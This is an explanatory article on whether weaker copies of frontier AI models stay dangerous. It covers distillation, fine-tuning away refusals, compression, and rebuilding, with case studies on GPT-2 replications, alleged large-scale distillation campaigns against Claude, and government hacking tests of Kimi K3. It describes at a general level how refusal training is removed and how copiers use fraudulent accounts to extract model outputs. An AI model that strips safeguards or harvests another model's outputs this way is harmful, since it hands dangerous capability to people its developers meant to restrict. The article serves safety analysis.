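# Are Weaker Copies of Dangerous AI Capabilities Still Dangerous?

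## What is a weaker copy of a dangerous capability?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Some of its abilities would substantially help a person who wanted to cause serious harm, and researchers call these dangerous capabilities. Most of these abilities soon appear in other models. Competitors train new models on the original model's answers, outsiders modify models that anyone can download, and other teams build something similar from scratch. A copy is any model or system that reproduces part of another model's ability in one of these ways. Copies are often less capable than their originals, and the practical question is whether these weaker copies are safe.

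Hacking is one dangerous capability. Most software contains flaws that its makers have not noticed, and an attacker who finds one first can use it to break in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using software tools) found such flaws. Defenders want the same ability, since they can only repair flaws they know about. In biology, the worry is that a model could guide a novice through weapons work that normally takes an expert. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help of that sort, which is a weak finding. How much help should count as dangerous is a separate problem. Developers approach it through uplift (how much the model raises a person's chance of success over the best alternative)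 and capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for extra protections).

Developers protect such models with two kinds of safeguards. Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards of this kind as "baked into the model parameters". System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include filters that check requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious use, and bans on abusive accounts. They work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers access it remotely.

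The difference matters once a developer releases the model's parameters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Whoever downloads it gets a model with refusal training, which they can then try to train away. The filters and account bans do not come with the file, and the developer cannot recall it. The section on open-weight models in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also starts from the premise that release is irreversible and the safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

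### Four routes to a copy

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. In its simplest form, a developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and trains the student until it gives similar ones. The practice is legitimate in itself. Companies distil their own flagship models to get smaller and cheaper ones, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. The student's quality depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has.

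Outsiders distil models without permission too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but three US security agencies made a similar charge against a longer list of companies that September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

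A student tends to lack whatever its developer failed to collect. Companies usually hide the teacher's internal record of how it worked through a problem, because that record can help others reproduce the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes an attempt to extract it. The student does not inherit the teacher's system-level safeguards, which run on the servers of the teacher's developer. It may not inherit much of the teacher's refusal training either. The Frontier Model Forum holds that students with distilled coding skill have learned "little, if any" of it, though its brief offers no measurement. The student's safeguards therefore depend mostly on what its own developer adds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that developers of distilled models have added too few safeguards for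 the abilities they acquired, and that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, distilled the hacking-related skills of leading US models.

A quicker way to make a copy is to fine-tune a released model, which means taking an open-weight model and training it a little further on a small set of chosen examples. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. The copy loses the original model's refusals, often on purpose. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models before and after removing their refusals and found that they scored about the same on a test of hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models, but a different method of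 removing refusals did almost no such damage. So a copy made this way is weak mainly if the original model was weak.

Compression shrinks a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, either by cutting the number of parameters or by storing each one with fewer digits. It overlaps with distillation, because developers often make a small model by training it on a large one's answers. The smaller model probably loses some knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues tested the Llama 3 family of open-weight models on four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The model with 405 billion parameters got about 85% right and the one with 1 billion about 55%. Blind guessing would give 25%, so a model roughly four hundred times smaller kept about half of the margin over guessing. The small model is not a compressed version of the large one, so this is only a rough guide to how much knowledge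 compression removes. Compression does not target refusals, and small models can refuse. The Llama models, as their developer released them, typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests.

Independent rebuilding starts without the original model's parameters or answers. The builders may have a published description, or may know only that the capability is possible. They lack every detail the original developer kept private, and their copy inherits none of the original's safeguards. In a variant that needs no new model, an expert takes an ordinary model and writes software that divides a job into steps, gives the model tools, checks the results and tries again after failures. Part of the capability is then in the software, and it tends to be narrow because the expert built it for one kind of job. The ordinary model keeps its refusal training and any filters from its host, though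 whoever set those limits may have designed them for a less capable system.

### Ability and limits vary separately

"Weaker" normally describes only how much a copy can do. The four routes also leave different limits on what people can use a copy for, and a less capable copy does not necessarily have tighter limits.

| | Most limits on use remain | Most limits on use are gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Most of the ability remains** | A developer's own smaller version of its model, which it hosts behind its filters | A strong open-weight model after someone has trained away its refusals |
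| **Little of the ability remains** | A heavily compressed model that still declines harmful requests | A poor rebuild that never had refusal training |

Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two in a single number, which they call effective dangerous capability. It is a model's score on dangerous tasks multiplied by the share of harmful requests it complies with:

effective dangerous capability = ability × compliance

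An ideal test would give a model realistic harmful requests and have experts grade the answers. As far as the researchers know, no such test exists, and publishing one would be risky. They therefore measure ability and compliance separately. They test ability with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. To test compliance, they give the model about 1,100 openly harmful requests and have a second AI model judge whether it complied.

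Suppose a model has ability 0.80 and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If a copy has a quarter less ability (0.60) but complies with 95% of harmful requests, its effective dangerous capability is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, about fourteen times the original's. The copy's ability would have to drop to roughly 0.04 for its effective dangerous capability to match the original's.

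The invented figures are close to real ones. Most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05 on the biology questions, but once their refusals were removed, they complied with up to 95% of harmful requests. The gap also widened with size, because the modified versions grew steadily more dangerous by this measure while larger originals scored about the same as smaller ones, their better refusals offsetting their greater knowledge. A developer who tests only the original version would miss that growth.

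Dombrowski and colleagues call the number "only a proxy measure", and it can be too high or too low. A model that knew nothing and picked answers at random would have ability 0.25 on a four-option test. With compliance of 0.95, it would score about 0.24, six times the original's score in the invented example, but it would be useless. The compliance figure can also miss answers that a persistent user sometimes gets by rephrasing a request the model at first refused, so the original's 0.04 may be too low.

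A deeper problem is that the measure treats ability as a smooth average. A score of 0.60 could belong to a model that succeeds at every task six times in ten, or to one that always completes the easier 60% of tasks and never completes the rest. If a harmful project depends on one of the hard tasks, the first model might let a patient attacker succeed and the second would not, yet both have the same effective dangerous capability. The number still supports a more modest conclusion, that one can infer very little about danger from a fall in ability without also knowing what happened to the limits.

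### The GPT-2 copies of 2019

People argued over weaker copies well before any model could find software flaws. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs after being trained only to predict the next word in a large body of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would hold back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and release a much smaller one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared fake news articles, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so keeping the parameters private was the main limit on its use, and that limit would not apply to any rebuilt copy.

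Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, set out to make a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the work took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the expensive hardware for free. OpenAI had not published its training code or all of its settings, so he guessed some of the settings and collected his own training text. He planned to release the result on 1 July.

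Leahy's copy was worse than the original, though he thought the two were about equal until OpenAI helped him measure it. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 on three standard tests of text prediction, where lower is better, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but differences in set-up made his model worse. He doubted that it wrote as dangerously well as even the smallest GPT-2, which was already public.

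Leahy still decided against release. He believed he had found the model's faults and that they were easy to fix, and that someone could use it as a "shortcut" to a stronger model at lower cost. But his main reason was that, after talking with researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, he had come to believe that people in the field needed to get into the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous.

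Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their copy of GPT-2 that August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that its prediction scores were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Google again provided the computing time, worth about $50,000. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group, and found that most of its settings carried over, so they probably avoided the guesses that had made Leahy's attempt fail. They decided to publish because they thought that if two beginners could build the model, many others could too, and that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

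By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. One reason OpenAI gave for the release was a survey in which people rated how credible they found the text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and a version half its size scored 6.72, so the weaker model was nearly as good for the misuse OpenAI had feared. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of anyone misusing either model.

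Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later compared the episode to a market bet, in which someone can be right about what is coming but still have little chance of timing it (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Copies have since become much cheaper to make. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison also quotes, estimated in January 2026 that training GPT-2 had cost OpenAI about $43,000, and that he could train a better-scoring model in three hours for $73.

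## How much of a strong model's ability passes to a model trained on its answers?

The people who copied GPT-2 in 2019 worked from a published description and text they had collected themselves. A developer who distils a model has more useful material, because they can train on as many of its answers as they can gather. In 2023 researchers found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but very little of its knowledge. By 2025, models trained on stronger models' worked solutions were closing most of the gap with them in competition maths, and rather less of it in science. The gains from large commercial distillation campaigns are harder to tell, because outsiders see only the finished models.

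### From probabilities to plain text

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a way to transfer the ability of large, expensive networks to small ones. A network gives a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Given a photo of a car, it might give "lorry" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. These probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other, so a small "student" network trained to match them learns more from each example than it would from the correct label alone.

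The network first computes a raw score z for each option i, then converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all the options j, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. If three options have scores of 5, 2 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At T = 5 they are about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, which makes the difference between the two lower-scoring options much easier to learn from.

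Training then adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far off it is. Hinton and colleagues used a weighted average of two parts:

L = w · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − w) · (−log q′)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for option i and qᵢ is the student's, both at the same high temperature. The first part is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. In the second part, q′ is the student's probability for the correct answer at the ordinary temperature of 1. The weight w balances the two parts, and the researchers got their best results with most of the weight on matching the teacher. The factor T² corrects for the high temperature, which would otherwise shrink the first part's influence on training.

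In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the probabilities the large one assigned to each digit, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they adjusted a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned most of what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

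A language model does the same thing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with every token in its vocabulary as an option. Its developer can see all the probabilities. An outsider who pays for access usually sees only the text, and so trains the student on a simpler loss:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the student's probability for that token, given the question and the answer so far. The formula is the first part of the earlier loss at T = 1, with the teacher's probabilities replaced by 1 for the token it produced and 0 for every other token. The outsider doesn't see the probabilities the teacher gave to near misses, which seems like a serious handicap.

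### Measuring what comes across

To compare methods, researchers need a measure that takes account of where the student started. The usual one is performance gap recovered, the share of the difference between base model and teacher that the copy closes:

performance gap recovered = (copy − base) / (teacher − base)

Suppose the base model scores 20 on a test, the teacher 80 and the copy 44. The copy has gained 24 of a possible 60 points, or 40% of the gap. It also has 55% of the teacher's score, but that is a different measure and makes the copy look closer to the teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that Burns and colleagues introduced the gap measure in 2023 for experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. The same calculation works when the teacher is the stronger model. The result can be negative if training made the model worse, and it can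 exceed 100% if the copy outperforms its teacher. It applies only to the test used. By this measure, Hinton's student model recovered 91% of the gap on digit recognition.

A student model that sees only the teacher's text can still recover most of the teacher's advantage, at least in maths. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) compared several kinds of access on school-level maths problems. Matching the teacher's full probabilities recovered 56.5% of its advantage, and matching only the few most likely tokens recovered 11.8%. Ordinary training on 2,000 of the teacher's step-by-step answers recovered 96.1%. The choice of training text also mattered a great deal, since matching full probabilities on general encyclopedia text recovered only 15.3%. Hiding the probabilities therefore gives a developer little protection if it still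 sells the worked answers.

### The 2023 result: style without much knowledge

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, several groups trained small open models on its answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitators. They trained base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online.

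Models trained on ChatGPT's answers did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on tests with fixed answers in general knowledge, factual recall and programming. Training them on more of ChatGPT's answers did not help. Yet in blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers judged around 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The researchers showed that the imitator had impressed raters by copying ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, about as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. Nearly all the imitator's answers also had an authoritative tone. In one example about machine learning, its answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Raters with no expertise and little time could easily miss such errors.

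The researchers also tried to copy a single skill, an experiment that gets less attention but matters more for dangerous capabilities. They used about 6,000 examples generated by ChatGPT to train a model to answer Wikipedia-style factual questions. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 on this test and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad mix of conversations lowered the base model's score to 15, widening the gap by 45%. Training on the targeted examples raised it to 27, closing 64% of the gap. So even in 2023 narrow copying worked fairly well, and a person who wants one skill from a model has a much easier job than a company that wants to match all of its abilities.

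Gudibande and colleagues thought that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use what it already knows. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than a pre-training set, so they did not expect it to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. Using a larger base model, however, improved the scores substantially. Their explanation has held up better than the "false promise" in the paper's title because it also accounts for later developments.

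### Better base models and written-out reasoning

By early 2025 the base models were much stronger, and the best teacher models wrote out long chains of reasoning before they answered, so a student model could train on that reasoning as well as the answer. DeepSeek used R1, its first major reasoning model, as a teacher in this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company generated 800,000 training samples with R1 and fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family.

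We can calculate how much of the gap the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered on three tests: AIME (a US school competition with 30 hard problems), MATH-500 (easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions). The starting scores come from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Test | Qwen 32B before | After training on R1's samples | R1 itself | Gap recovered |
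|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

These percentages are approximate because the "before" column is for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the model, a close relative of the one DeepSeek started from, and because different teams ran the tests. Even so, no plausible correction would bring the percentages close to the 2023 results.

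The students kept more of R1's ability in maths than in science, especially the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 83.9 on MATH-500, not far below R1. On AIME it scored 28.9, well below R1 but ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024 that did not write out long reasoning. On the science questions it scored 33.8, where guessing among the four options would give 25. A small model can apparently learn a way of working through problems, but it has less room for the facts that science questions require. It also fell much further behind R1 on hard problems than on easy ones.

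DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning, without any samples from R1. In this method, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0 on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled one, and it scored lower on every other test too. At that size, training on a strong reasoner's answers took less computing power and produced a better model than reinforcement learning alone.

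Muennighoff and colleagues tested how little training data would be enough. They collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning on each, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. Its AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0, and to 56.7 when the researchers also controlled how long it worked on each problem. Gemini scored 60.0. Training alone therefore closed 70% of the gap between the two models, and training with the added control closed 90%, though the test has only 30 problems and the remaining gap is one problem.

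The 1,000 examples seem not to have taught the model much new mathematics, since only 53.6% of the sample solutions were correct and training on all 59,000 brought no substantial further gain. More likely the base model already had the mathematics, and the examples taught it to try an approach, check it and start again, which fits the explanation Gudibande and colleagues gave. The study's claim that the model did better the longer it worked needs correction. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models that nobody had distilled, so it need not have come from Gemini, and traced it mainly to the researchers cutting the reasoning short at the low end of the scale.

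A student trained on a recent model's answers can still be weak. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on reasoning from three commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). On simple word problems, the student's score rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. On harder competition problems, it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and answers without the reasoning. The starting scores were so low that part of the gain probably came from learning how to set out an answer. DeepSeek's student, half the size, had scored 84% on the same kind of competition problems, so the base model and the amount of data probably matter more than how recent the teacher is.

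The same study also tested summaries of the reasoning, which are often all that customers see. Students trained on these summaries did worse than those trained on the full reasoning but still learned a fair amount. Students trained only on final answers generally learned the least.

### Teacher strength, student size and data

The experiments so far each involve a few models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained a large number of students and teachers, with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of data, to find a formula for how good a student will be. They measured quality by cross-entropy, the loss a model incurs when it predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. In outline, their law is:

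L_S = L_T + g · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. N is the number of parameters in the student and D the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's, though some students in the experiments ended up slightly better than their teachers. The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is compared with how strong the student could have become without one.

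The teacher's size and training data enter the formula only through L_T, so two teachers that predict text equally well produce equally good students, even if one is many times larger. The factor g also produces the capacity gap, in which the student improves as the teacher improves, but only up to a point. After that the student gets worse, because the teacher's predictions have become too hard for it to match. Someone training a small copy might therefore get a better result from a middling teacher than from the best one available.

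Small models also seem to struggle at times to learn from stronger models' written reasoning, even when it is correct, according to earlier findings cited in *Beyond Imitation* (2026). To test a given pair of models, the paper proposes showing the student the first part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish the rest. If it rarely can, the solution is poor teaching material for that student, even if the mathematics is good.

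Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation is worth using. With enough data and computing power, ordinary training always matches or beats it. Distillation does better only below a certain budget, which grows with the size of the student, and only if a teacher already exists or will have other uses. If the teacher would serve only to produce one student, it is better to train the student directly. A company copying a competitor's model already has a teacher available, because the competitor has paid to train it.

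The exact numbers are not a reliable guide for such a company, because the students in these experiments saw the teacher's full probabilities, trained from scratch on general web text, and were small by current standards. The s1 result suggests that fine-tuning a strong base model on a few skills can take far less data.

### What the large campaigns show

Anthropic's accusations give some idea of how much data real copiers collect. In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and gave a separate count for each. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic added Alibaba, in what it called the "largest known distillation attack". *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, a US think tank concerned with technology competition, brings the four cases together.

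| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Reported targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | multi-step reasoning with tools, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |

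The usual total of 44.8 million exchanges, from roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts, may already be far too low. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation among the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic now accuses seven Chinese laboratories and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. This figure can't be added to the June figure for Alibaba, which covered 22 April to 5 June, because the two periods overlap.

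Anthropic says it made the February attributions with high confidence. It traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is fairly specific evidence that the companies were involved. The counts are less certain, since Anthropic supplied them and used the same statement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Some of the traffic also came through resellers who mixed it with requests from unrelated customers, so the totals depend on how well Anthropic separated the two.

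NSA, CISA and FBI describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. On that rough assumption, the 28.8 million exchanges would contain about 29 billion tokens, nearly 200 times the largest imitation set that Gudibande and colleagues used. That is about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, the model underneath R1. It is far too little to replace pre-training, but the s1 study improved one skill in a good base model with much less. This is consistent with reports that the companies concentrated on a few valuable skills.

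In some of the traffic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. DeepSeek could then use the grades for reinforcement learning in its own model, which is different from ordinary imitation. Anthropic says that companies also use Claude to generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues had mentioned that using the stronger model in this way might work better than the plain imitation they tested. Imitation experiments could therefore understate how much of the performance gap a well-run campaign recovers.

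The three US agencies go further than Anthropic. Their September 2026 advisory names six companies (the four above, plus StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu) and describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale of a campaign, though it shows how much effort a company put in, is weak evidence of how much its model improved.

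The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists twelve US models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after both had been released (V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025). Two of the twelve, GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), came out after the period the agencies give, which ends in "mid-2025". DeepSeek released updated versions of its models during 2025, and the agencies may have had those in mind, but they do not say so. The list cannot explain how the original R1 became so good, because only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a smaller variant were available in time.

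None of the three companies accused in February had replied in public or to reporters when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek comes closest to an answer in its R1 paper, where it writes that it pre-trained V3 only on web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pre-training. The paper does not address Claude or later versions of DeepSeek's models.

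### Why a narrowing gap settles little

People often point to benchmark scores as evidence of copying. SCSP charts the best US and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. The US lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to roughly 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158.

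These numbers fit copying and independent work equally well. Chinese companies would trail the leaders by a modest distance if they learned mainly from US models, but also if they developed the same methods themselves with fewer chips. The US lead grew during 2025, when distillation was well under way according to the agencies. That might mean copying had little effect, or that the lead would have grown even more without it. SCSP itself concludes that benchmark data cannot separate the two causes, and it credits Chinese companies with real engineering advances.

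In a model trained on the recent internet, it may be impossible to separate copying cleanly from independent work, and R1 is a good example. DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, raised an early version's score on AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company repeated the experiment on a smaller Qwen model that was released before the first reasoning model and therefore could not have trained on a reasoning model's output. It scored 22.3%, against 7.9% for the standard version. So a good part of the progress did not require a teacher model. But V3 had absorbed some of OpenAI's answers from the web before the reinforcement learning began, and nobody knows how much that helped.

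A model's writing style is a hint about where some of its training text came from. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked leading models to say which company's AI had written a given story or article. The best of them named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from eight other developers. They usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's. The Kimi result agrees with the advisory, which says Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The Qwen result is odd, given that Anthropic accuses Alibaba of the largest campaign against Claude. Style is also a poor guide to how much ability passed along with the text, since the imitators of 2023 picked up style easily while their scores stayed flat.

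More direct tests for distillation are in development. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train one set of comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and another only on reference answers. They then check which set a suspect model resembles when it predicts the teacher's reasoning. With small models, the test identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs only the suspect's parameters. A positive result from either test would show that distillation took place, but not how many benchmark points it added.

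Measuring how much ability passes to the student would require training the same base model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, and comparing the results. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model comes close, and the distilled version scored 25.6 points higher on AIME. For Kimi K3 and the latest Qwen models, only the companies that trained them have what is needed to run the comparison.

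## Does the dangerous part come across with the rest?

A teacher model that refuses to help with hacking might produce student models that are good at everything except hacking, because its answers give them nothing on the subject to learn from. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, seems to fit this pattern. It scored 158 on Epoch's combined index, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own general ranking, put it third, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A week after the announcement, two government institutes reported that it was far behind the leading US models at hacking. Most of that gap probably has a more ordinary explanation than copying that carried over the useful skills but not the dangerous one.

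### What the two governments measured

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran two tests on Kimi K3, one on writing exploits and one on attacking a network. The results are in their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its makers never intended. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the exploit test, ExploitBench, from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Chrome's developers have since fixed them. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 along with the fix, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. Epoch AI describes the scoring as a ladder with 16 checkpoints, which starts with reaching the faulty code and making it crash and ends with full control. Full control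 means an attacker can run any code they like inside V8. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) compare this to taking over an entire browser tab. A program verifies each checkpoint, and the usual score is the average share of checkpoints reached.

The network test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Its builders deliberately left a 32-step route through the network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

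The table compares Kimi K3 with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The US exploit score comes from The Decoder's article on the institutes' findings, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
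| Network attack, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

On the usual scoring, 32% is about five checkpoints out of 16 and 76% is about twelve.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best US models did so six and seven times. TechInformed explains that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3's average of 17 steps does not mean it usually did half the work. Still, the institutes concluded from the one success that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone gives it access. A real attacker can also try more than ten times.

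The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for these tests. That was the right way to compare abilities, but it means the 76% describes models in a form that ordinary customers can't use. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. Somebody planning an attack might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable model with filters.

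### Did the teacher's filters keep hacking out?

The Decoder proposes an explanation for the gap. Suppose Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and multi-step tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacking computer systems, so those answers would contain very little about such attacks. Kimi K3 could then come close to Claude on ordinary tests without learning to write serious exploits.

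The explanation depends on Moonshot having copied Claude, as the White House alleged that month, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot's launch announcement, which came out before that accusation and is quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, instead attributes the model's strength to a new design and better training data. The company says these made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous generation. The announcement neither admits copying nor rules it out. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), so it is unlikely to be the source of most of Kimi K3's abilities. Moonshot would have had much longer to collect answers from older Claude models.

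The Decoder cites the US models' scores without safeguards as support for its explanation, because they reveal abilities that customers can hardly access and so can hardly copy. The scores do show that the models had abilities for the filters to block, but they would have been just as high if Moonshot had never seen an answer from Claude.

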